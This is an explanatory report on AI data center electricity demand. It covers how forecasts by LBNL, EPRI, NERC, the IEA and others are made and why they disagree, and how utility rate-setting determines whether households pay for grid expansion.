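# How Reliable Projections of AI Electricity Demand Are, and Who Bears the Cost

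## How electricity demand is measured and how a household bill is set

A data center is a building or campus that houses servers, storage and networking equipment, along with the cooling and backup power that keep them running. Email, video streaming, online banking and AI models all depend on data centers. Their share of US electricity use rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University literature review partly funded by Google.org. Utilities, the companies that deliver electricity to homes and businesses, expect AI to keep raising that share and are building power plants and lines accordingly. Regulators, economists and technology companies disagree about how far to trust the forecasts and whether households will pay for what the utilities build.

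### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment, and energy is the total it uses over time. A microwave rated at 1,000 watts, or one kilowatt, uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill, if it runs for an hour. Grid figures use larger units. A gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

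A data center's yearly electricity use is its average power draw multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. One with a maximum draw of 1 GW that runs on average at 80% of that maximum uses 1 × 0.8 × 8,760 = 7,008 gigawatt-hours, or about 7 TWh, a year. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the average American household's use at about 29 kWh a day, so 7 TWh is the yearly use of about 660,000 homes.

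Sites of that size now exist. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.04 GW of computing equipment in operation in November. The city of San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the computing load. Epoch AI also finds that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so the 80% in the example is the high end. At 60%, a 1 GW site would use 5.3 TWh a year.

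Gigawatts cause more confusion than terawatt-hours because people use them both for the equipment a building can hold and for the grid connection its owner has requested. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assume that data centers use about 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, but warn that this figure is thinly documented. They estimate that US data centers consumed 192 TWh in 2024, an average draw of 22 GW. That draw corresponds to about 44 GW of grid connections at 50% use, but only about 27 GW at 80% use.

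### Peak demand and load factor

Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so plants have to produce it at almost the moment customers use it. Planners therefore size a grid for its peak demand, the highest demand of the year, and add a margin. In most of the United States, demand is highest on summer afternoons and early evenings, when air conditioners are on, according to the older federal explainer *Energy in Brief*. At other times some plants and lines sit idle, but customers still pay for them. According to Ostrovsky, if data centers cut their yearly consumption by just 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times, the grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity. Ostrovsky adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

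Load factor is average demand divided by peak demand. The 1 GW data center above has a load factor of 80%. A household's is far lower. Using 29 kWh a day means an average draw of 1.2 kilowatts, and if the house reaches 5 kilowatts on an August evening, with the oven and the air conditioner both on, its load factor is 24%. (A whole neighborhood does better than a single house, since not everyone cooks at once.)

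Load factor matters because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose that keeping 1 GW of power plants and lines ready costs $200 million a year. A customer with a 1 GW peak and a load factor of 80% uses about 7 TWh a year, so the fixed cost comes to 2.9 cents per kWh. At a load factor of 40%, it comes to 5.7 cents.

Steady demand can lower the average cost of power where a system has spare capacity, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA compares this to an established airline route, where reliable passenger numbers allow lower average fares. Where a system has no spare capacity, new demand requires new plants and lines, and a data center that runs around the clock adds close to its full draw at the peak hour. The IEA also notes that operators fill data centers with servers gradually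 and often take a larger grid connection at the start than they need. As a result, a utility cannot tell at the outset what peak it will have to serve.

### How much data centers use now

The 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues calculate for 2024 was 4.7% of US electricity. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, by Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) at EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, puts the current share at 4 to 5%. These shares go out of date quickly. In the Berkeley model, consumption rises another 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, which would be nearly 6% of the 4,051 TWh that Rivera Rivota and colleagues report for the whole country that year.

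The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That is about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh of world consumption given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The 1.5% often reported in the press is a share of the electricity that plants generate, some of which never reaches a customer.

All of these figures are estimates, because nobody keeps a register. Sattler (2026), in *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*, reports that modelers at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had to combine news reports, utility filings and costly, incomplete private databases to project data center demand. The Berkeley team multiplies shipments of servers and chips by the power it assumes each one draws. Under this method, even estimates for past years can change. The Congressional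 Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites the laboratory's earlier figure of 176 TWh for 2023, but the growth rate in the laboratory's new edition implies about 168 TWh, mainly because analysts have since lowered their counts of chips shipped.

Other estimates are much higher. The Energy Institute, an industry body that uses data from S&P Global, counts nearly 313 TWh for the United States in 2025 (McCarthy 2026, *Data centers use more power in the US*). Much of the gap comes from differences in scope. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), compares the Energy Institute's world total of 788 TWh with the IEA's 485 TWh and traces up to two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. The rest probably comes from method, since S&P starts from installed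 capacity and has to assume how heavily it is used. For the United States, the Berkeley numbers deserve the most weight because they exclude cryptocurrency and the team publishes its assumptions.

AI's share of the total is much harder to determine. The IEA attributes about 155 of the 485 TWh to AI-focused data centers, and Our World in Data estimates that such sites probably use around 2% of US electricity. The market research firm Gartner puts the worldwide consumption of AI-optimized servers at about 95 TWh in the same year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. The IEA and Gartner figures are compatible because the IEA's covers whole facilities, including cooling, while Gartner's covers only one class of server. Neither measures AI work itself, some of which runs in ordinary data centers.

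Data center operators could resolve much of this uncertainty but have not. Their environmental reports do not list AI separately, as de Vries-Gao (2025) notes in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, and often lack the information needed to work out even a company's total data center electricity use. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT*, cite the IEA's observations that AI is becoming harder to distinguish from other computing and that studies define AI differently.

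Researchers have to infer AI's electricity consumption from chip sales, and their estimates depend on how AI servers operate, which outsiders cannot observe. Smith and colleagues used to assume that AI servers answering users' queries run at 40% of their computing capacity. Industry experts told them that this was far too high, and they now use a rate that reaches only 20% by 2030. Some experts suggested that an idle AI server draws as much as half of its maximum power, but a hardware architect at a large chipmaker confirmed the team's original figure of 20%.

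Better numbers may come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. In March EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot surveys, for which it had identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia. On November 27 the agency proposed a yearly survey of data centers of 1 megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt) or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

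### The parts of a household bill

Most of an electricity bill pays for generation (power plants and their fuel), transmission (the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances) and distribution (the local poles and wires). The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, gives average shares of 58%, 13% and 29%. The average consumer spends about $1,760 a year on electricity, or $147 a month, according to EIA. At those shares, about $85 of the monthly amount would go to generation, $19 to transmission and $43 to distribution, though the split varies by utility. The price also covers the cost of financing this equipment and, at for-profit utilities, a return for the owners, according to EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices*.

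Distribution is now the largest item in utility spending. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that yearly capital investment in distribution rose 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion, mostly to replace old equipment and strengthen the system against extreme weather. This spending can raise household bills even in towns with no data center nearby.

### Two ways of paying for power plants

How a household pays for the generation part of its bill depends on its state. In a traditionally regulated state, one utility owns the power plants, transmission lines and local wires, and a state commission sets rates that let it recover its costs and earn a return. Customers there pay for a new plant once the commission approves the cost.

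Other states have restructured, or "deregulated." Independent companies own the plants and sell their output in a wholesale market run by a grid operator. The largest U.S. operator, PJM, covers 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to Illinois, and Washington, D.C. Generators bid a price, the operator accepts the lowest bids first, and the last bid it needs sets the price that every accepted generator receives. Suppose a region has 6 GW of plants bidding $20 per megawatt-hour, 3 GW bidding $40 and 3 GW bidding $70. At a demand of 8.5 GW, every running plant receives $40. If a data center adds 1 GW of demand, the operator has to call on the third group, and every running plant receives $70, including those that bid $20.

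In a regulated state, new demand affects bills slowly, through what the utility builds and what the commission allows it to charge. Wholesale prices can rise as soon as supply tightens. Where the grid operator also runs a capacity market, an auction that pays generators to be available at a future peak, prices can rise before the new demand exists. These increases reach households with a delay, since many pay an averaged rate. Local wires are a monopoly in both regulated and restructured states, and commissions regulate what utilities charge for them.

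Rivera Rivota and colleagues note that regulated rates and competitive markets often operate side by side, and a utility with regulated plants may still trade in PJM's markets. A national average of electricity prices includes both systems.

### From forecast to bill

A rate case is the proceeding in which a utility asks its state commission to change what it charges. The commission first settles the revenue requirement, the total that the utility may collect in a year:

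revenue requirement = (rate base × allowed rate of return) + depreciation + operating costs

The rate base is the value of the plants, lines and other equipment in service, minus depreciation to date. Operating costs include fuel, maintenance and taxes. The commission then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households and factories, and sets the charges for each. Most arguments over cost shifting concern that division. Investor-owned utilities asked for a record $18.2 billion in rate increases in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. The formula gives these utilities a reason to build, because they earn a return on capital but only recover what they spend on fuel.

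The load forecast does its work years before the rate case. A utility projects demand, draws up a plan to meet it and seeks approval for the plants and lines in the plan. It can seldom wait to see whether the demand turns up: a data center can open within two to three years, and the power system needs longer to build, as IEA's *Energy demand from AI* explains. In outline:

**load forecast → plan → new plants and lines → rate case or wholesale market → household bill**

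This example uses invented round numbers to show how a demand forecast can affect a household bill in a regulated state. A utility that sells 20 TWh a year expects a 1 GW data center and builds a $2 billion plant to serve it, with a 40-year life and an allowed return of 7%. In its first year, the plant adds $140 million of return and $50 million of depreciation to the revenue requirement, or $190 million before fuel. If the data center opens and uses 7 TWh a year, and all customers pay the same charge per kWh, the plant adds 0.7 cents per kWh, or about $75 a year for a household that uses 29 kWh a day. If the data center never opens, the $190 million is spread over the original 20 TWh, and the household pays about $100 a year for the plant.

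This calculation is deliberately crude. It leaves out what the data center would pay toward existing plants and lines, which would lower everyone else's share. It also assumes that the commission charges all customers alike and lets the utility recover the full cost of a plant that nobody needed, though a commission can refuse to do either.

The NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Energy Affordability* notes that utilities recover such investments over the useful life of the equipment, typically decades. Customers could therefore still be paying in the 2060s for a plant that a utility builds in 2026 on a mistaken forecast. If a forecast is too low, Sattler writes, the grid becomes less reliable and customers pay later for the repair.

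## The main views on the projections and on who pays

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that data centers use more electricity every year. How much more they will use and who will pay for it are separate questions. Some critics of data centers think the forecasts are far too high, while others accept the forecasts and so worry about electricity bills.

### Skeptics of the forecasts

Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers for decades, is the best-known skeptic. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) compares past forecasts with actual generation, using yearly filings from 14 utilities and grid operators that account for about three-quarters of US generation. From 2009 to 2023, generation rose slowly and the forecasts were typically too high. The 2023 forecasts jumped to 26% growth by 2033 for the whole group and about 75%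 for Georgia Power. Koomey and colleagues found no explosive growth in the national data, and US electricity use fell in 2023.

Skeptics attribute part of the jump to double counting. Developers ask several utilities about rates and incentives before choosing a site. In Canary Media's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand*, Koomey gives the example of a developer that approaches five or more utilities but builds one data center. If five utilities count the request, the same data center appears in five forecasts. PJM told Fortune (2025) that utilities cannot easily identify the duplicates because developers often keep their other requests secret for competitive reasons. In a report published by the Southern Environmental Law Center, the consultancy London Economics International (2025) concludes that the resulting errors tend to overstate demand rather than cancel out.

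Utilities also have a motive to believe the requests. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (2026) that they see data centers as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to increase sales, investment and profits. Investor-owned utilities earn their return on what they build, which gives outsiders a reason to check these forecasts but isn't evidence that any particular forecast is wrong.

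The skeptics also argue that efficiency gains could slow the growth in electricity use. According to Koomey and colleagues, the computing that a chip can do per unit of energy doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 and about every 2.6 years after that. Data center electricity use in the United States roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. The industry then focused on efficiency, and consumption barely grew from 2010 to 2018. Koomey and colleagues see the AI boom entering a similar phase, as shortages of chips and power push companies to economize. They concede that the main weakness of the comparison is that AI researchers have so far put every gain in efficiency into larger and more capable models, so electricity use has gone up. The earlier pattern will return only if efficiency starts to improve faster than demand for computing grows.

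Koomey has kept to this position as the forecasts have climbed. In a March 2026 guide, he and GridLab, a nonprofit that gives technical advice on clean energy, advised regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth (Koomey (2026), in *New report out today*). In August, Koomey (2026), in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, reported that only one of Ohio's four major utility areas, AEP Ohio, had seen significant growth in recent years. He wrote that it "is just not true" that explosive growth is happening everywhere. This evidence is about past growth, so it does not show that the forecasts for 2030 are too high in the places where data centers cluster.

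NVIDIA, which sells most of the chips in AI data centers, paid for the 2025 report, and Koomey discloses other funding from Amazon, Microsoft and AMD. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, because these companies gain if regulators worry less about power demand but lose if investors start to doubt AI's growth.

### The evidence that the growth is real

The most official statement of the opposite view comes from NERC, a nonprofit regulator that sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid under FERC's oversight. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) projects that summer peak demand in its territory, which includes Canada, will rise by 224 GW over ten years, compared with 132 GW in the previous year's projection. New data centers account for most of the increase. James Robb, NERC's chief executive, told a House subcommittee on March 17 that demand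 is growing faster than supply (*Testimony of James B. Robb*, 2026).

NERC responds to the charge of speculation by saying that planners count a data center only once it has moved past the exploratory stage and made the commitments that trigger a grid study. Texas planners cut the load that new data centers request by almost half, because existing sites drew much less in their first years than they had requested. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, also drops most large projects that have no contract for transmission service and pushes back the expected opening dates of others. NERC therefore thinks its totals are probably lower than those of the technology industry and research organizations. Koomey and colleagues welcomed such changes in 2025 and expected them to make forecasts less uncertain.

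Still, NERC compiles forecasts that utilities and grid planners submit, so any bias in those forecasts carries over into its assessment. NERC also acknowledges that newer forecasts from ERCOT and PJM, which came too late for the assessment, show some projects slowing or failing to appear in the near term, even as requests for later years keep growing. The consultancy Grid Strategies replied to NERC in March that shortages may be less of a danger than the assessment suggests, partly because load forecasts can be too high (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*).

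Better evidence comes from a method that does not use grid requests. Smith and colleagues extend their count of server and chip shipments to include the industry's planned purchases. They project that data centers will consume 649 TWh in 2030, more than three times the 2024 level and 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. Duplicate requests cannot inflate this estimate, because a developer that asks five utilities for the same connection still buys each server only once. The estimate depends on the industry carrying out its purchase plans and on assumptions about how hard the servers will run.

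Spending plans also suggest that demand will grow. *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty*, from RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, notes that data center operators keep raising their planned capital spending, although many individual projects run late. Market analysts keep raising their forecasts too. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reports that the research firm BloombergNEF now expects US data centers to need 194 GW in 2035. In December 2025 the firm expected 106 GW, which was itself 36% above its April 2025 forecast. This 2.5-fold rise in 15 months might mean that the early forecasts were far too low, but it also shows that such forecasts are only weakly constrained.

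Bank of America analysts expect data center demand to exceed utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 GW through 2030, according to *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (Wilden, 2026). They think operators will fill the gap partly with gas plants and batteries on their own sites. If so, a utility's load forecast could be too high even if all the demand is real, because operators would supply some of the power themselves.

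Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) falls between the two camps. It adds up the forecasts that utilities file with FERC. In 2022, utilities expected the national summer peak to grow by 24 GW over five years. By 2025 they expected 166 GW, roughly 90 GW of it from data centers. Canary Media reports that Grid Strategies checked these forecasts against other methods, such as industry analysis of technological bottlenecks, and found that utilities may be overstating the growth. Grid Strategies puts the excess at roughly 25 GW, which would leave 141 GW, still more than double the 64 GW that utilities had forecast a year earlier. The comparison dates from November 2025, and at least one major analyst has since nearly doubled its own projection, so the gap between the utilities' forecasts and other estimates may have narrowed.

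### How households could end up paying

Consumer advocates argue that households already subsidize data centers. Jacobs, whose employer relies on donations, argues that they do so through the cost of both power lines and power plants. He has found billions of dollars of planned transmission projects whose only purpose is to connect very large data centers. Utilities normally recover transmission costs from all their customers. If a commission divides those costs according to each customer class's share of peak demand, and households make up 40% of the peak, then households pay 40% of the cost of a line that only a data center needs.

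Jacobs cites the market monitor's analysis of PJM, where the cost of power plants to meet the new demand adds as much as $9 billion a year to customers' bills, and he expects this to continue. He also doubts that data center owners will stay long enough to pay the costs regulators assign them, and calls the protections so far "half-measures." Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative similarly argues that rate cases and special contracts let utilities move data center costs onto the public.

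### Average cost and incremental cost

The power industry replies that a large, steady customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone. EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026) makes this argument most fully. EPRI is a nonprofit that works with more than 450 companies, many of them utilities.

EPRI compares a utility's average cost per kilowatt-hour sold with the incremental cost per kilowatt-hour of serving a new customer, which includes new plants and lines as well as fuel. The average price falls if the incremental cost is below the average cost and rises if it is above. The incremental cost can be lower because the system has spare capacity, which spreads the cost of existing plants and lines over more kilowatt-hours, or because new plants are cheaper to build and run than the existing fleet.

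Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year at 12 cents per kWh, which brings in $1.2 billion. A data center then adds 2 TWh of annual demand.

- If the new supply costs 9 cents per kWh, it adds $180 million. The total is $1,380 million over 12 TWh, or **11.5 cents**.
- If the new supply costs 18 cents, it adds $360 million. The total is $1,560 million over 12 TWh, or **13 cents**.

These results assume that everyone pays the same price, but large customers often negotiate their own. Suppose the supply costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and the data center pays only 8. It pays $160 million of the $1,380 million total, leaving the other customers to pay $1,220 million for their 10 TWh. Their price rises from 12 cents to 12.2, although the average price fell. Conversely, if the supply costs 18 cents and the data center pays all 18, the average rises to 13 cents while everyone else still pays 12.

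| Cost of new supply | Price the data center pays | Average price | Price for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cents | same as everyone | 11.5 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 18 cents | same as everyone | 13.0 cents | 13.0 cents |
| 9 cents | 8 cents | 11.5 cents | 12.2 cents |
| 18 cents | 18 cents | 13.0 cents | 12.0 cents |

A change in a state's average price is not enough to show whether households gained or lost. This matters for the statistical studies EPRI cites, in which states with faster demand growth had smaller price increases. The pattern was weaker for residential prices than for the overall average.

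Data centers look attractive in this framework because of their high load factor. The consultancy E3 puts it at 80 to 90%, compared with 30 to 40% for homes (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Headlines*). In E3's illustration, a utility recovers the cost of 100 MW of new capacity in about 13 years from a data center and about 16 years from households. E3's load factor for data centers is higher than Epoch AI's estimate, and EPRI cautions that planning assumptions may not match how sites operate.

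E3 also modeled a single 100 MW data center in Virginia under the current large-customer tariff of Dominion Energy, the main local utility. It assumed that Dominion had no spare capacity and would have to build new plants and transmission. Over the life of the equipment, in today's money, the data center would pay $836 million and cost $799 million to serve, a net gain of $37 million. The gain would be $166 million with cheaper sources of power, but with more expensive ones the data center would cost the system $92 million more than it paid. Spread over all of Dominion's sales, the $37 million comes to $0.000027 per kWh, or about 30 cents a year for a household that uses 29 kWh a day.

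CloudHQ, a data center developer, paid for this work and reviewed the report before publication. Even so, the results are mixed. Bertolacini and colleagues acknowledge that in many places new supply now costs more than the existing average, and their own results range from a clear gain to a clear loss. The modeling supports only the claim that one data center roughly covers the cost of serving it under one well-designed tariff, which is narrower than the headline.

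Utilities also point to contracts. EPRI describes an agreement that Northern Indiana Public Service Company announced in November 2025 to serve Amazon data centers. The data centers would need 2.4 GW by 2032, about as much as all of the utility's other customers together. A separate affiliate would invest $7 billion in plants, storage and lines, and the utility forecasts that it will return about $1 billion to customers as credits over 15 years.

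### Why the answer varies from place to place

Many analysts conclude that new demand can either raise or lower other customers' rates. EPRI is among them, despite its paper's title. It expects new demand to lower rates more often where power is already expensive, because new plants can then match or beat the existing average cost, and less often where old, cheap plants keep that average low. It also warns that spare capacity has become scarce. In 2024, NERC projected that about half of North American jurisdictions could have too little reserve capacity by 2029.

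EPRI adds that a data center's effect on bills should be judged against what customers would have paid in the future without it, because utilities are replacing old plants and equipment anyway. If bills would have risen regardless, a new customer that shares the expense can make the rise smaller, even if supplying it costs more than today's average.

Regulation decides who gets the gain or bears the loss. Rivera Rivota and colleagues conclude that future prices depend heavily on how well regulators carry out the measures meant to protect households. They warn that without coordination, costs could shift to other customers because data centers are built faster than power plants. California State Assembly committee staff similarly found in *AI's Energy Impacts* (2026), written for a January hearing, that the state had so far avoided any effect on rates from data center growth, but that this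 was "not guaranteed."

### What a wrong forecast does to bills

The savings in EPRI's argument depend on the forecast demand arriving. In the example where new supply costs 9 cents, suppose 6 cents pay for plants and lines and 3 pay for fuel. A utility that builds for 2 TWh then owes $120 million a year for the plants and lines, whether or not anyone uses them. If the data center never opens and the commission lets the utility recover the full cost, the other customers pay 13.2 cents. If half the demand arrives, everyone pays about 12.3 cents, and if all of it arrives, everyone pays 11.5. At least two-thirds of the forecast demand has to arrive for the other customers to pay no more than their original 12 cents.

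A contract can move this risk to the data center. If the data center must pay the $120 million even when it uses no electricity, the other customers' rate stays at 12 cents. But EPRI notes that a 15-year contract may cover only a fraction of the life of plants and lines that last 30 to 50 years.

*Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the E3 consultant Stephen Bessasparis that the Future of Life Institute helped fund, describes the best-known American failure of this kind, which predates data centers. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year for two decades, and forecasters assumed that this growth would continue. The Washington Public Power Supply System therefore began building five nuclear plants. After the energy shocks of the 1970s, demand fell far short of the forecasts, and the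 agency finished only one plant. In 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, and some customers in the region still pay for the unfinished reactors.

Forecasts that are too low can also do harm. Bessasparis cites August 2020, when a heat wave pushed California's demand above planning targets and nearly half a million people lost power. This is why a reliability regulator can worry that an uncertain forecast is too low while a consumer advocate worries that it is too high. Two other E3 consultants, Ramirez and Olson, argue in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth* that planners should stop relying on a single forecast and adopt rules that work across a range of outcomes.

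The dispute over the projections is therefore connected to the dispute over who pays. Households can pay more if the demand arrives and new supply is expensive, or if it does not arrive and the plants built for it sit idle. Bills can fall only if most of the demand arrives and the data centers cover the cost of serving them.

### Questions of fact that divide the views

- **How far did earlier projections overshoot, and does that record apply to AI?** Koomey's case leans on the record. NERC's does not.
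- **What share of the requested data centers gets built, and how much of its connection does a finished one use?** NERC thinks planners have already discounted for both, while skeptics think the discounts are too small.
- **Have household rates risen faster or slower where data centers have grown?** The industry's argument predicts slower growth, at least where spare capacity existed.
- **How much have forecasts already raised prices in wholesale and capacity markets?** Jacobs's $9 billion a year depends on the answer.
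- **When commissions divide up costs, do data centers pay the full incremental cost of serving them?** If they do, a rise in the average price need not reach households.
- **Will the contracts hold if an operator leaves early or runs out of money?** E3's results assume that the tariff works as written.

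## How current projections are made and why they disagree

Forecasters estimate data center demand in 2030 by counting the servers that companies will probably buy, counting the buildings that developers plan, or extending a trend in spending or computing use. These methods draw on different evidence, which explains much of the disagreement. The rest arises because forecasters use "demand" to mean different things.

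### Equipment models

An equipment model starts with the machines. In its simplest form:

**energy = number of servers × power per server × utilization × cooling overhead × hours**

Utilization here is the servers' average power draw as a share of their full power. Cooling overhead is the building's total electricity use divided by that of the computing equipment, a ratio engineers call power usage effectiveness (PUE). *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses PUE values of 1.1 to 1.2.

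Take a million accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI computing, each with a maximum draw of 1.2 kW:

- 1,000,000 × 1.2 kW = 1.2 GW at full power
- 1.2 GW × 70% utilization = 0.84 GW on average
- 0.84 GW × 1.2 overhead = 1.01 GW for the whole site
- 1.01 GW × 8,760 hours = about **8.8 TWh a year**

A 10% error in any input produces a 10% error in the result. Power per chip also keeps changing. Mughees and colleagues report that one of NVIDIA's newest racks, which holds 72 accelerators, draws 190 to 230 kW, or about 2.6 to 3.2 kW per accelerator with the rest of the rack included. A million of these accelerators, run the same way, would use 19 to 24 TWh a year.

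The model that Smith and colleagues run at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) adds a running count of machines, in which each year's stock equals the previous year's plus new shipments minus retirements. In their main case, AI servers retire after five years.

The second is idle power. A server waiting for work still draws electricity, so its average power is the average of its working and idle draw, weighted by the time spent in each state. Suppose an AI server works 20% of the time at full power and draws 20% of full power when idle. Its average is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.2) = 36% of full power. If both figures are 30%, the average is 51%. Both are poorly measured, and for the million 1.2 kW chips, this small change of 10 percentage points in each raises the total from 4.5 to 6.4 TWh.

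The shipment counts come from market research firms, mainly IDC. Analysts can see orders six months to two years ahead, and beyond that they rely on judgment. IDC has cut its forecast of 2030 accelerator shipments by as much as half since the data behind the laboratory's 2024 report, but between mid-2025 and December 2025 it substantially raised its forecast of what buyers will spend. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the industry's move to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. Custom chips, which companies such as Google design for themselves, are even harder to count. IDC's US forecast uses the world total for them because nobody publishes how many go abroad.

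The IEA also relies on server shipments for the near term, as PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* notes. Smith and colleagues call its method broadly consistent with theirs. Yet the IEA's 2025 edition projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, while the Berkeley reference case is 649 TWh, about 50% higher, largely because the two teams expected different numbers of chips.

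### Project lists

Equipment models don't estimate where data centers will be built, but a utility has to know whether one will open in its territory. Utilities and grid operators therefore start with a list of proposed sites and lower the total to allow for projects that may not be built.

*Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) describes E3's version of this method, which is one of the more explicit. The forecaster first lists existing sites and checks the list against utility data. Sites under construction make up near-term growth, and announced plans make up medium-term growth. Growth after that has to be estimated from demographic and economic trends, because nobody has announced those buildings yet.

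The forecaster then adjusts seven inputs. Three concern construction: the share of projects that open, how long they take to open, and how quickly the present boom fades. The fourth is the ramp rate, which is the time from first power to full operation. The last three describe a running site: its hourly pattern, the share of its connection that it uses at the system's peak, and its load factor. Some of these inputs change only the timing of the load. In one utility's territory, E3 capped new large-load additions at 1,100 MW and got the same total load in 2045 as in its base case, but nearly 3 GW less in 2035. That difference matters a great deal to a utility deciding this year whether to order a gas plant.

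EPRI applies the method to the whole country, and its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the share of projects it assumes will be operating by 2030. The table applies those shares to a hypothetical utility with 17 GW of proposals. EPRI's low scenario includes "most" projects under construction, and the table uses 90% for "most".

| Scenario | Under construction (3 GW) | Advanced planning (4 GW) | Early planning (10 GW) | Operating by 2030 |
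|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 25% | 0% | 3.7 GW |
| Medium | 100% | 75% | 10% | 7 GW |
| High | 100% | 100% | 30% | 10 GW |

The same 17 GW of proposals can lead to a forecast of 3.7 GW or, in the high scenario, 10 GW. Forecasters discount the proposals this heavily partly because some requests are speculative or duplicates.

Utilities discount projected demand in different ways, and Bessasparis and colleagues describe four. Georgia Power assigns each project probabilities for its location, choice of supplier, timing and size, simulates thousands of outcomes and uses the median. AEP Ohio counts only customers that have signed agreements. Arizona Public Service forecasts each large customer separately from its contract milestones, and Dominion blends high and low cases into a moderate one. A national total of utility forecasts therefore adds numbers that mean different things.

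The list also keeps changing. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 2 GW in December 2024 and expanded the plan to 5 GW in 2026. The added 3 GW equals about 14% of the average power draw of all US data centers in 2024.

### Extrapolation from spending or computing demand

Consultancies and banks often start with planned capital spending, divide it by the cost of a gigawatt of data center, and multiply the result by expected use. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 billion and a gigawatt costs $40 billion including chips (both figures are invented). The company can build 2.5 GW, which at 70% use consumes about 15 TWh a year. If higher chip prices raise the cost of a gigawatt to $50 billion, the same budget covers only 2 GW, which consumes about 12 TWh.

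This method is useful because companies publish their spending. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects a further 75% rise in 2026. But a fixed cost per gigawatt is misleading when spending and chip counts diverge, as they do in IDC's forecasts, with spending up and chip counts down.

Forecasters can also estimate electricity demand by multiplying the number of tasks AI does by the energy each one takes. The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If it keeps falling tenfold a year while the number of tasks grows 15-fold a year, electricity use rises by half each year, or 7.6-fold over five years. If the number of tasks grows only 12-fold a year, electricity use rises 2.5-fold over five years. Nobody can forecast the growth of AI use precisely enough to tell which of these cases is more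 likely.

The mix of tasks makes projection just as difficult. The IEA estimates that video generation, reasoning and agentic work (in which a model carries out a job over many steps) use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If 1% of simple queries are replaced by tasks that use 1,000 times the energy, total consumption rises 11-fold.

McKinsey uses a proprietary demand model and reports the results as growth rates. From 34 GW in 2025, US data center demand grows 19% a year if construction is constrained, 23% if current momentum continues and 27% if AI demand accelerates. Each step of four percentage points adds 15 to 18 GW to demand in 2030.

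### The projections side by side

| Source and date | Method | Scope | Projection | End year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | Equipment, with supply bottlenecks | Data centers, world | 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand | 2030 |
| Smith and colleagues (LBNL), June 2026 | Equipment | Data centers, US | 649 TWh; range 521–843 TWh, or 9.5–15.3% of US use | 2030 |
| EPRI, February 2026 | Project lists | Data centers, US | About 380–790 TWh, or 9–17% of US use | 2030 |
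| McKinsey, 2026 | Proprietary demand model | Data centers, US | 96 GW; range 81–114 GW | 2030 |
| NERC, 2026 | Planners' forecasts, added up | All demand, US and Canada | Summer peak up 224 GW; previous edition, 132 GW | 2035 |
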